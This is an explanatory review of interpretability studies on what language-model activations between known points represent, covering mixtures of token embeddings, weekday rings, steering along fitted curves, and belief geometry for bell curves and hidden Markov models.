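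A mixture of two feature directions had to be pushed further than either direction alone. The researchers describe the effect with an exponent p. If the model is equally sensitive to two features, an equal mixture needs a push that is larger by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40, so the push had to be about 6 per cent larger. For random directions, p was about 2, so no extra push was needed. The models therefore favour single features over mixtures, but only slightly.

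Steering the model towards low wealth and female gender together nevertheless produced a clear blend, with both themes in the text. These attributes are compatible because a person can be both poor and female, unlike "quiet" and "a", which cannot both be the next word in a sentence.

### How far the two experiments disagree

The difference between "smooth" and "abrupt" is partly a matter of description. In the experiment with 50 pairs of objects, the steepest slope averaged 6.2. That is well above the 1.2 that marked the nearly straight curves in Qwen2-0.5B, and not far below the 10 that marked the sharpest. The comparison is rough, because one slope measures the probability of an answer and the other measures the movement of the final activation. Both slopes are compatible with an S-shaped curve.

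The choice of words probably matters too. "Apples" and "bananas" fit into the same sentences, as do "mist" and "dust", but different kinds of words follow "very" and "in". Related words may therefore have a more gradual boundary between them, or none. Weekdays are a harder case because their activations lie around a ring.

Depth is unlikely to explain the difference. The mixture of fruits entered before the first layer, so it passed through at least as much of the network as the mixtures added after that layer, which should have made its border sharper. But it was in the middle of a prompt and could affect the answer only through attention, whereas Janiak and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token. Neither group tested the other's word pairs in its own set-up, so we can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of their position.

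Results also differ between models. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception to their findings, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B, perhaps because they used a different method or a newer version of Gemma.

Green could also be a narrow stable region of its own between the regions for apples and bananas. The curves for pairs of prompts might not show such a region, because they plot only how far the output has moved from one end.

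### Mixtures of words as a model reasons

Some researchers feed mixtures of words to language models to improve their reasoning. A reasoning model normally writes out its steps before it answers, and the embedding of each token that it writes becomes its next input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, instead feed in the average of the likely tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

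e = Σ pₖ eₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of token k and eₖ is its embedding. The hope is that the model can then follow several lines of reasoning at once. Zhang and colleagues justify this with an approximation. If f(e) is the model's prediction after receiving the vector e, then

f(Σ pₖ eₖ) ≈ Σ pₖ f(eₖ)

The left side uses one run on the mixture in place of the separate runs on each token on the right. The two sides are equal if the prediction changes linearly between the tokens, but it does not in stable regions. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and there is a sharp border at the midpoint, the left side is close to the first token's prediction alone, while the right side is a mixture of both predictions.

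Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report improvements without any extra training. For the model QwQ-32B, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions rose from 83.8 to 86.3 per cent, and another model's correct solutions became 22 per cent shorter. These figures come from the best of several combinations of settings, which favours the new method. The method also includes a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for many steps in a row. Without that rule, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 83 to 73 per cent. Zhang and colleagues explain that models have never been trained on mixtures and may start repeating themselves.

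Their results were far worse for true midpoints, with accuracy on AIME 2024 falling to 7 per cent when they gave the top five tokens equal weight instead of weighting them by probability. The probability-weighted mixtures probably did better because they consist almost entirely of one token. In *The Illusion of Superposition*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured the entropy of the weights, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and 1.61 nats when five tokens have equal shares. The average in QwQ-32B was 0.18 nats, about the same as for a mixture that is 95 or 96 per cent one token. They also found that replacing a mixture with its largest component hardly changed the model's activations.

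That result would be unsurprising for any mixture so close to a single token. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They chose steps where the two most likely tokens led to different predictions and set the tokens' weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. To follow each token through the network, they translated the activations at every layer into likely next words and compared these with the words that each token produced alone. Both sets of words became more prominent in the first two or three layers. After that, the match with the more heavily weighted token rose to 100 per cent and the match with the other declined. This resembles the gradual sharpening in GPT-2, and it means that even a fairly balanced mixture can end up with the meaning of one of its tokens.

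Wu and colleagues also found that Soft Thinking generally did worse than ordinary reasoning where the program picks each token at random according to its probability. They then added random noise to the weights, so that a different token sometimes had the largest share. The table gives average scores on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems.

| Model | Ordinary reasoning | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
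|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking probably comes from varying which token has the largest weight in the mixture. With noise, the mixtures beat ordinary reasoning by at most about one point, so there is little evidence that processing several words at once helps.

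### When training includes mixtures

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, seems to cause much of this behaviour. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. An untrained copy spread its predictions over almost the whole vocabulary, while the trained model concentrated them on a few words in its last layers. The effect grew gradually during training, as the borders between stable regions did. These confident predictions do not show that the model has chosen one of the words in the mixture, since two quite different words can have the same likely successor.

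Small models can learn to represent several possible next steps at once if their training rewards it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models from scratch on multi-step deduction puzzles about invented categories, with statements such as "every dax is a wug". Between the question and the answer, the model received its own last activation as the next input instead of a word. At these intermediate steps, the model gave the correct next category the highest probability but also gave other possible categories a substantial share. A two-layer model solved 94.5 per cent of the puzzles with these steps and 13.8 per cent without them. In models already trained on ordinary text and then trained further in much the same way, removing the steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the models trained from scratch, the in-between vectors represent uncertainty that later computation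 uses, which is much stronger evidence that such vectors are meaningful than a plausible output would be.

Large-scale training can include mixtures too. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model for a time on averages of neighbouring tokens. Such averages would pass the test of occupancy during that stage. The method then returns to ordinary training, because a model trained only on averages predicts the next few tokens without their order and so produces nonsense.

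### Answers that suit both words

The finding that models follow the largest component does not explain "green", which is not specific to either "apples" or "bananas". *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) offers a possible explanation from another kind of model. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at once. If the answer can be either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", filling both blanks independently may give "Harry Wars". Replacing each blank with a mixture of the likely words and the blank marker makes this error less common.

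Kawamura and colleagues compared two rules for how a model might combine the words in a mixture. For two words a and b, with predictions pₐ and p_b, the rules for the probability of an answer y are

average: (1 − α) pₐ(y) + α p_b(y)

product: pₐ(y)^(1 − α) × p_b(y)^α, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

The average represents uncertainty about which word is meant. The product favours answers that are plausible for both words, because an answer that is very unlikely for even one of them gets a low score. On 70 short prompts, the predictions of all four models were closer to the product than to the average, by a factor of 2.6 to 26 on a standard measure of difference. The researchers had not trained these models on mixtures.

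The product rule could make green the most likely answer at the midpoint between apples and bananas, even if neither fruit is especially green and the model has no default colour for fruit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives apples a 74 per cent probability of being red, 25 per cent green and 1 per cent yellow, and gives bananas the same figures with red and yellow swapped. At the midpoint, the average gives red and yellow 37.5 per cent each and green 25 per cent. The product gives green 59 per cent and the other two about 20 per cent each.

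The same rule may help to explain why one component usually dominates. Suppose that each of two words makes its own continuation almost certain and gives the other's a probability of one in a million. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted average of the two predictions gives the first continuation a probability of 60 per cent, while the weighted product gives it 94 per cent. As the weight shifts from one word to the other, the product changes along an S-shaped curve, which is steeper the more the two predictions differ. This would fit the gradual change between "mist" and "dust" and the abrupt one between "very" and "in".

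This remains a hypothesis for the models in the fruit experiment, which generate text from left to right rather than by diffusion. Interpolating between cherries and blueberries would test it against the explanation that "green" is a default answer. Both are fruits, but ripe ones are rarely green, so if a model still answered "green" halfway between them, the default would be the better explanation.

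## The points between Monday and Tuesday

Apples and bananas have no natural order, so it is hard to say what a model should put between them. The days of the week do have an order, and a point between Monday and Tuesday could have a definite meaning. It could stand for a time, such as late on Monday night, or for doubt about which of the two days someone means. It could also have no settled meaning, if the network has seven separate states with nothing between them. Researchers have tested all three possibilities in language models. ("Weekdays" here includes Saturday and Sunday.)

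### Seven days in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break each activation down into a few recurring directions, and grouped similar directions together. In each model, one group responded to the days of the week, and the activations rebuilt from that group lay around the circle in calendar order.

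A model can have such a circle without using it. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved 8, about as many as it would by guessing, even though its activations also form a circle.

For the two more successful models, the researchers gave day number k the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and learned which part of the activation matched it. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set the rest of it to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the models do compute with the seven positions.

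The researchers also tested points that don't correspond to any day, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle, not its distance from the centre. But the researchers recorded only the highest-scoring day for each point, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would show up as one day or the other whether the model changed gradually between them or switched abruptly.

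The activations for ordinary mentions of the days formed seven clusters with gaps between them. To see whether anything could fill the gaps, Engels and colleagues wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the activations for the "very early" phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for the "very late" phrases lay closer to the next. This was the first evidence that the circle might represent continuous time.

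The circle is not evidence of that. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to the statistics of text. It shows that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. If the same holds for days, the similarity of days i and j has the form g(i − j), where the interval i − j is counted around the week. A table of similarities with this form breaks down into waves that run around the week. If similarity falls off smoothly with the interval, the slowest wave is the strongest, and its cosine and sine are the two coordinates given above. This calculation uses only the seven days, not the times between them.

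Simon (2026) points out in *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics* that the months form a rough circle even in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, so no activation could lie between January and February. Simon bet Karkada a beer that he could find ten seemingly unrelated words whose vectors form a circle. A vocabulary of 25,000 words contains about 3 × 10³⁷ sets of ten, and a search that kept replacing the worst-fitting word worked well. Nobody picked the seven days from trillions of candidates, so their circle is no accident, but the example shows that a shape on its own can reveal little about meaning.

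### Fitting a curve through the days

To steer a model between the days, Wurgaft and colleagues had to decide what path the circle takes from one day's point to the next. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They reduced each activation to the 64 dimensions in which the activations varied most, then averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points, one for each day.

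They joined the seven averages with a periodic cubic spline. A spline is a chain of short curves, each described by a cubic polynomial, whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. "Periodic" means that the end of the chain joins smoothly to the beginning. The curve passes exactly through the averages, but between them the smoothness requirement determines its path, not any recorded activation.

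Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. They described each output by eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. To measure how far apart two outputs p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

The square root applies to each probability separately. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the vector of their square roots has length 1, so every output lies on a sphere. Two outputs that have nothing in common, such as certainty of Monday and certainty of Tuesday, are at distance 1. An even split between the two days is at distance 0.54 from either. The curve through the seven average outputs was also a loop in calendar order, because the model gave most of the remaining probability to days near its answer.

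The researchers then compared distances along the two curves. They also steered the model from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve of activations or in a straight line. At each step, they measured the distance between the model's output, p, and the nearest point on the curve of outputs, q, as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), then added up these distances. They did the same with letters of the alphabet, months and people's ages.

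| Task | Correlation with output distances, curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from output curve, steering along curve | Departure, steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues call this jumping teleportation. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an account of the work from Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers are based, gives the example of steering from Monday to Friday. The curve led through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, but along the straight line the model predicted some tokens that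 were not days.

Cutting across a circle does not obviously explain the jumps. On a flat, even circle, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday is about a fifth of the way out from the centre, in the direction of Wednesday and Thursday. If only the angle mattered, the model should still pass through those days. But seven points can differ in up to six dimensions, and the dimensions outside the plane of the circle presumably help distinguish each day from its neighbours.

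Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing outputs along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce them. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, where 1 is perfect.

These results are good evidence that the curve is a better route than the straight line between distant days, but much weaker evidence about what lies between neighbouring days. The weekday correlation uses 91 points on each curve, 84 of which the researchers placed between the averages. Two loops that pass through the same days in the same order at similar spacing will agree closely whatever lies between those days. The measure of departure has a similar weakness, because between two days it compares the output with a fitted curve rather than with outputs the model produced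 on its own. The steering methods also differed in more than their paths. Steering along the straight line replaced the entire activation, while steering along the curve replaced only the 64 chosen dimensions. Leaving the rest of each prompt's activation in place may have kept the curve's outputs more ordinary.

The route matters less between neighbouring days. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is still 90 per cent of the way from the centre to the circle.

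In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested random points from all around such a curve, including the gaps between days. They mixed these points into a model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, then scored the answers from 0 to 2 based on whether they mentioned days, how fluent they were, whether they followed the instructions and how many different days came up. The curve scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, more than any other method, but 1.71 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best method based on a flat subspace scored 1.81. The points in the gaps therefore seem to give coherent output about days. But a model that treated each of them as the nearest day would also do well on this test, since any clear mention of a day counts as a success.

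### Seven steps around the ring

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) uses the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that every point on a fitted curve has a meaning. Gupta and colleagues argue that, to support this assumption, researchers need to show that in-between activations occur naturally (the test of occupancy) and that they affect the model's behaviour as in-between values should (the test of use). They ran both tests, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues.

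Their prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the day's token after layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. If a is the original activation, c is the average for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve, the new activation is

a + σ(u) − c

This moves the day around the ring but leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When Gupta and colleagues moved u around the ring at a constant speed, the output stayed almost the same near each day and changed quickly between days. This pattern resembles the stable regions between pairs of prompts.

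They also measured the model's sensitivity at points on, inside and outside the ring. They used the Jacobian, which here relates small changes in the layer-2 activation to changes at layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, and these extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

The size of the effect depends on the direction of the push. The table shows the ratio of each model's sensitivity between the days to its sensitivity at the days.

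| Direction of push | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The evidence for steps along the ring is therefore strong in Llama and Mistral and modest in GPT-2 XL. The broader claim, that sensitivity is low around each day in every direction, is based on differences of 9 to 39 per cent in two of the models. GPT-2 XL shows no such difference.

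The seven English names for days contribute to the steps but don't fully explain them. Gupta and colleagues picked their sentences partly so that the model wouldn't have to choose one of these names. Where they measured the effect, the names had only 2.1 per cent of the probability for the next token, compared with 73.9 per cent in the arithmetic questions. The scores for the names still changed a lot as the researchers moved around the ring. When the researchers blocked all 14 tokens for the names, the effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern.

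### Time of day

If the ring represented continuous time, one day would take up about 51 degrees, and the point halfway from Monday to Tuesday would be 12 hours from either. Gupta and colleagues looked for this kind of representation using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours.

The activations encoded the time, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. The activations varied most along a direction that tracked the hour, and this direction was at 88 degrees to the plane.

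The remaining 0.2 per cent matches what Engels and colleagues found. Early times moved a day slightly towards the previous day, and late times moved it towards the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If the days were evenly spaced around the ring, 6.3 degrees would be about three hours, so even the earliest and latest times left most of each gap empty. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

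A small shift could still matter if later layers used it, so Gupta and colleagues tested this. They took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted. They then moved the activation for the day in one of three ways, by the same amount each time.

| Movement | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | less than 0.02 hours |
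| In a random direction | less than 0.03 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "early" | −1.8 hours |
| Off the ring, towards "late" | +1.1 hours |

Moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. This is convincing because moving off the ring did change the predicted time, which shows that the model uses information about time at this token and that the experiment could detect a change. The off-ring effect was expected, since the researchers had derived that direction from the difference between late and early prompts. But if the ring also carried the time of day, moving along it should have had some effect.

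### Doubt about the day

The points between days could instead represent uncertainty, which would fit the smooth transfer of probability from one day to the next that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts that varied how often something happened on each of two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged in five stages from always the first day to always the second, and the two days were one, two or three days apart. They recorded the layer-28 activation at the full stop.

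As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest day's spoke hardly changed. When the wording favoured the second day, 76 to 95 per cent of the activations were on that day's spoke, and they moved outwards again as the preference grew stronger. An evenly balanced prompt therefore gave a weaker version of one of the two days instead of a point between them.

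Averaging all the prompts together would have hidden this pattern. If half the prompts about Monday and Wednesday lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their average points towards Tuesday, which none of the prompts mention. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by averaging the two groups separately.

The pattern also appeared with five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds. But the groups did not separate cleanly for neighbouring days, because the two spokes are so close. The evidence that expressions of doubt lie off the arc is therefore weaker for Monday and Tuesday than for pairs such as Monday and Thursday.

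Wurgaft and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B to add larger numbers of days, which made its answers less certain. When they grouped the activations by the size of the number, each group formed a circle, and the circles stacked into a curved cylinder. Moving around a circle changed the day, and moving between circles changed how widely the model spread its probability. Here too, natural uncertainty varied along its own direction and did not fill the gaps between the days.

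### Days in ordinary text

Things other than time and doubt might lie between days. To search more widely, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text that ended with the name of a day, and recorded the activation at that name.

When the activations were plotted directly, those for a single day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 of the ring's radius. This is large compared with the 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the activations did not form seven neat clusters. Many natural activations fell between days, where the curve has only an arc.

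Gupta and colleagues then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. Changing the context mostly shifted the whole ring of days without rotating it. When they subtracted each excerpt's average across its seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and seven clusters appeared.

Whether the arcs pass the test of occupancy therefore depends on what counts as between two days. A "Monday" in one context can lie where the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday lies in another. But it is not between the two days in its own context, because "Tuesday" has moved by the same amount in the plane. The clusters are good evidence that context rarely turns a day partly into its neighbour.

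The search tested only how earlier words in the excerpts affect the activation at the name of a day. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" in "Monday night" cannot depend on "night". The search would therefore have missed any in-between meaning that forms at a later word.

### Why the layer matters

The two teams steered at different places, so smooth change along the curve and steps along the curve don't necessarily contradict each other. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activation at the last token after layer 28, when the model had almost finished computing its answer, whereas Gupta and colleagues changed it at the day's token after layer 2, before nearly all of the computation.

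Suppose that the remaining layers only convert the activation into scores, and that Monday's score minus Tuesday's falls steadily from +4 to −4 along the path. If Monday and Tuesday are the only options, Monday's probability is 98 per cent at the start, 88 per cent a quarter of the way along and 50 per cent at the midpoint. Now suppose that five earlier layers each pull the point towards the nearer end, following the formula 3α² − 2α³ used above for GPT-2. They move the quarter point almost all the way back to Monday, so Monday's probability there is still 98 per cent. Near the midpoint, these layers make the probability change much faster.

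Gupta and colleagues confirmed the difference with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering at the day's token after layer 2 gave steps, and steering at the last token after layer 28 gave smooth change. This comparison changes both the layer and the token, so it can't isolate the effect of depth. In a separate measurement that does isolate it, the researchers kept the steering at layer 2 and measured its effect at later and later layers. The contrast between the days and the gaps grew with depth.

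In "What day is two days after Monday?", the activation at "Monday" represents the day in the question, while the activation at the last token comes to represent the answer, Wednesday. Steering at "Monday" produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Steering at the last token never worked before layer 18 but succeeded 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. A midpoint in a late layer therefore splits the model's probability between two possible answers, as uncertainty would. A midpoint in an early layer lies on a border between two days, and later layers turn most nearby points into one day or the other.

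### How far the result reaches

Gupta and colleagues object to assuming that the arcs are meaningful because the seven points are, though they do not regard the circle as spurious. They also point out that their measurements depend on where the spline runs. A different curve through the same seven averages might cross less sensitive regions, but anyone who steers along a fitted curve faces the same uncertainty.

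This interpretation of the sensitivity minima relies on earlier findings that natural activations tend to lie in stable regions. Researchers do not fully understand what causes these regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably indicates that an activation is in-distribution. The experiments on time, doubt and ordinary text support the same conclusion without depending on this assumption.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, question the related assumption that a model uses the whole of a curve for one purpose. Fel also worked on the manifold steering study. They trained a very small model to report the largest number it had seen so far in a sequence, and its vectors for the numbers 1 to 1,000 lay along a curve. The model used a number's position along one direction to compare it with others, and the remaining directions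 to identify it. The paper does not discuss the weekday arcs.

To show this, they replaced one part of a number's vector with the corresponding part from a larger number. Replacing the position along the comparison direction made the model treat the number as larger in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, but changed which number it reported in fewer than 1 per cent. Replacing everything else changed the reported number in 92 per cent of cases and the comparison in fewer than 3 per cent. Both kinds of mixed vector were off the curve, yet the model used each part in an orderly way. Whether a point is on the curve therefore doesn't determine whether it has a clear function.

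The weekdays may also be unusually likely to give seven separate states, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, to later work. Wurgaft and colleagues include one such concept among their examples, the position of a car driving in a valley. They trained a small network to predict video frames of the car, then fitted a curve through the network's average activations in up to 100 narrow ranges of position, so recorded frames support the curve along its whole length. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while points on the straight line gave a blurred car or one in an ambiguous place. The car passed through other positions between any two on the curve, whereas no day lies between Monday and Tuesday.

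## Halfway between two probability distributions

A bell curve centred on 300 and one centred on 700 have a definite bell curve halfway between them, whereas Monday and Tuesday have no such midpoint. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a language model as it inferred bell curves from lists of numbers, a task where researchers can check a midpoint against a right answer.

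They first have to decide what "halfway" means. Write N(μ, σ) for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. Averaging the probabilities of two such curves gives

½ N(300, 100) + ½ N(700, 100)

This distribution has two humps. Its mean is 500 and its standard deviation is √(100² + 200²), or about 224, because each hump has a standard deviation of 100 and is centred 200 away from the mean. It represents uncertainty about which of the two curves the next number will come from.

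Sliding the first curve halfway towards the second without changing its shape gives N(500, 100), a single hump with a spread of 100. This midpoint has the same mean as the two-humped average, but about 38 per cent of its numbers fall between 450 and 550, compared with 6 per cent for the average.

### Inferring a bell curve from a prompt

Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B prompts made up of hundreds of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, such as "533,460,689,432...". The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number can be compared directly with the curve the numbers came from. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely, although the model had not been trained for this task. A hundred numbers are too few to show the shape of such a wide curve, so the researchers suggest that the model is already biased towards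 bell curves.

They recorded activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number, for curves with a spread of 100 and means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700. When they plotted these activations along the directions of greatest variation, the nine means lay in order along a smooth, bent line. Prompts with a mean of 500 and spreads from 20 to 200 formed a second bent line, roughly at right angles to the first.

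Real prompts can have a mean of 500, so the middle of the first line contains recorded activations. The arcs that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted between weekdays had no recorded activations in the middle.

### Steering from 300 to 700

Sarfati and colleagues steered the model by taking last-layer activations from prompts with a mean of 300 and moving them in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. When they moved the activations along the bent line instead, the mean shifted to 500 and the spread stayed close to 100. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* independently reproduced both results.

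The main comparison uses only the mean and standard deviation of each prediction. These can't show whether the straight path led to two separate peaks, near 300 and 700, or to a single wide one.

The success of the bent path is less surprising given that the average activation for 500 is one of the points that define it. Feeding that activation into the end of the model should roughly reproduce the original prediction. A stricter test would fit the path without the prompts for 500 and see whether it still passed through the right place.

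Sarfati and colleagues did something similar with linear probes, simple classifiers that recognise each mean from the activations. They built a probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400, and it closely resembled one trained on real examples. The resemblance was much weaker in the reproduction, even with the researchers' own code. There is therefore stronger evidence that the model's states for known means lie along a smooth line than that the line can be used to predict missing states.

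It is harder to explain why the straight path failed. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it linearly into scores, which are the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant. A straight path therefore roughly averages the logarithms, like the product rule for mixtures of words. For N(μ, 100), the logarithm is −(x − μ)² / (2 × 100²) plus a constant, and the squares average to

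½ [(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 200²

The term 200² is the same for every x, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes it and leaves exactly N(500, 100). If the model's predictions were perfect bell curves, the straight path should have given nearly the right answer.

The model's predictions may have thicker tails than a bell curve. In N(700, 100), the number 300 is about 3,000 times less likely than 700. If the model made it only 100 times less likely, and also made 700 only 100 times less likely than 300 in N(300, 100), then at the midpoint 300 would be about three-quarters as likely as 500, instead of about one-seventh. Sarfati and colleagues attribute the widening to the bend in the line of activations, and thick tails could be one cause of that bend.

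### When the evidence changes

The researchers also gave the model 1,000 numbers from N(300, 100) followed by numbers from N(700, 100). An observer who assumed that a single bell curve had produced the whole list would keep a running average. After 1,000 numbers from each distribution, they would expect a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, the same values as for the two-humped average.

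The model adapted much faster. Its predicted mean soon settled near 700, while its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Its activations left the line representing bell curves with a spread of 100 and passed through a region of wider predictions. Natural inputs can therefore reach states off the line, and these states seem to represent uncertainty about what is producing the numbers. When the source switched back and forth several times, the model's transitions became quicker and more direct.

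### Beliefs inside a triangle

For some quantities, the average of two distributions is the right midpoint. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and produces a token at each step. To predict the next token well, the observer has to track how likely each hidden state is.

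One of these processes has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step it has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its current state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the others. It then produces the token for the state it is now in 85 per cent of the time, and each of the other two tokens 7.5 per cent of the time.

The observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, which is a simple example of a simplex. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for equal belief in all three. The midpoint of a side is an even split between two states, such as (½, ½, 0).

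When a new token x arrives, Bayes' rule updates the belief b:

new b = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of b T⁽ˣ⁾)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state while producing x. Starting from equal beliefs, the token A changes the probabilities of the three states to 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent. A second A raises the first to 97 per cent. If B comes after the two As, the probabilities become about 54, 42 and 4 per cent, close to the midpoint between the first two corners. Ordinary training sequences therefore lead to points between the states.

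These points also determine exact probabilities for the next token. In the first state, the next token is A with a probability of 77 per cent and B with a probability of 11 per cent. In the second state, the probabilities are swapped. At the midpoint, A and B each have a probability of 44 per cent, the average of the two. There is no state halfway between the first and the second, so the midpoint represents uncertainty about which of the two states applies, and the two-humped kind of average is correct.

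### Finding the triangle in a network

The network that Shai and colleagues trained has four layers and activations of 64 numbers. It saw only the tokens, never the hidden states. The researchers calculated the correct belief b for every possible input and used linear regression to find a table W and a vector c that best predicted it from the activation a:

b ≈ W a + c

The mean squared error was 0.0004 before the network's final rescaling step and 0.0003 after it, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted points also reproduced the fractal pattern, with finer structure at smaller scales, predicted by the theory for the correct beliefs. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so they no longer matched the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre, so the pattern was not simply a result of the regression's flexibility.

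The researchers used a second process to test whether the activations reflected only the next-token prediction. This process has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this arrangement only when they combined activations from all layers.

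### Moving a belief on purpose

A regression shows that an activation contains information about a belief, but the network may not use the directions that the regression picks out. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the three-state network from 2024 uses them. They shifted its activations towards 496 evenly spaced beliefs in the triangle and compared its predictions with the correct ones.

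Steering in the plane found by ordinary regression had almost no effect. The reason is visible in the formula for the weight that regression gives to one direction, if the directions are chosen so that the activations vary along them independently:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so even a tiny covariance can give a huge weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary. In this network, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for over 90 per cent of the total squared weight.

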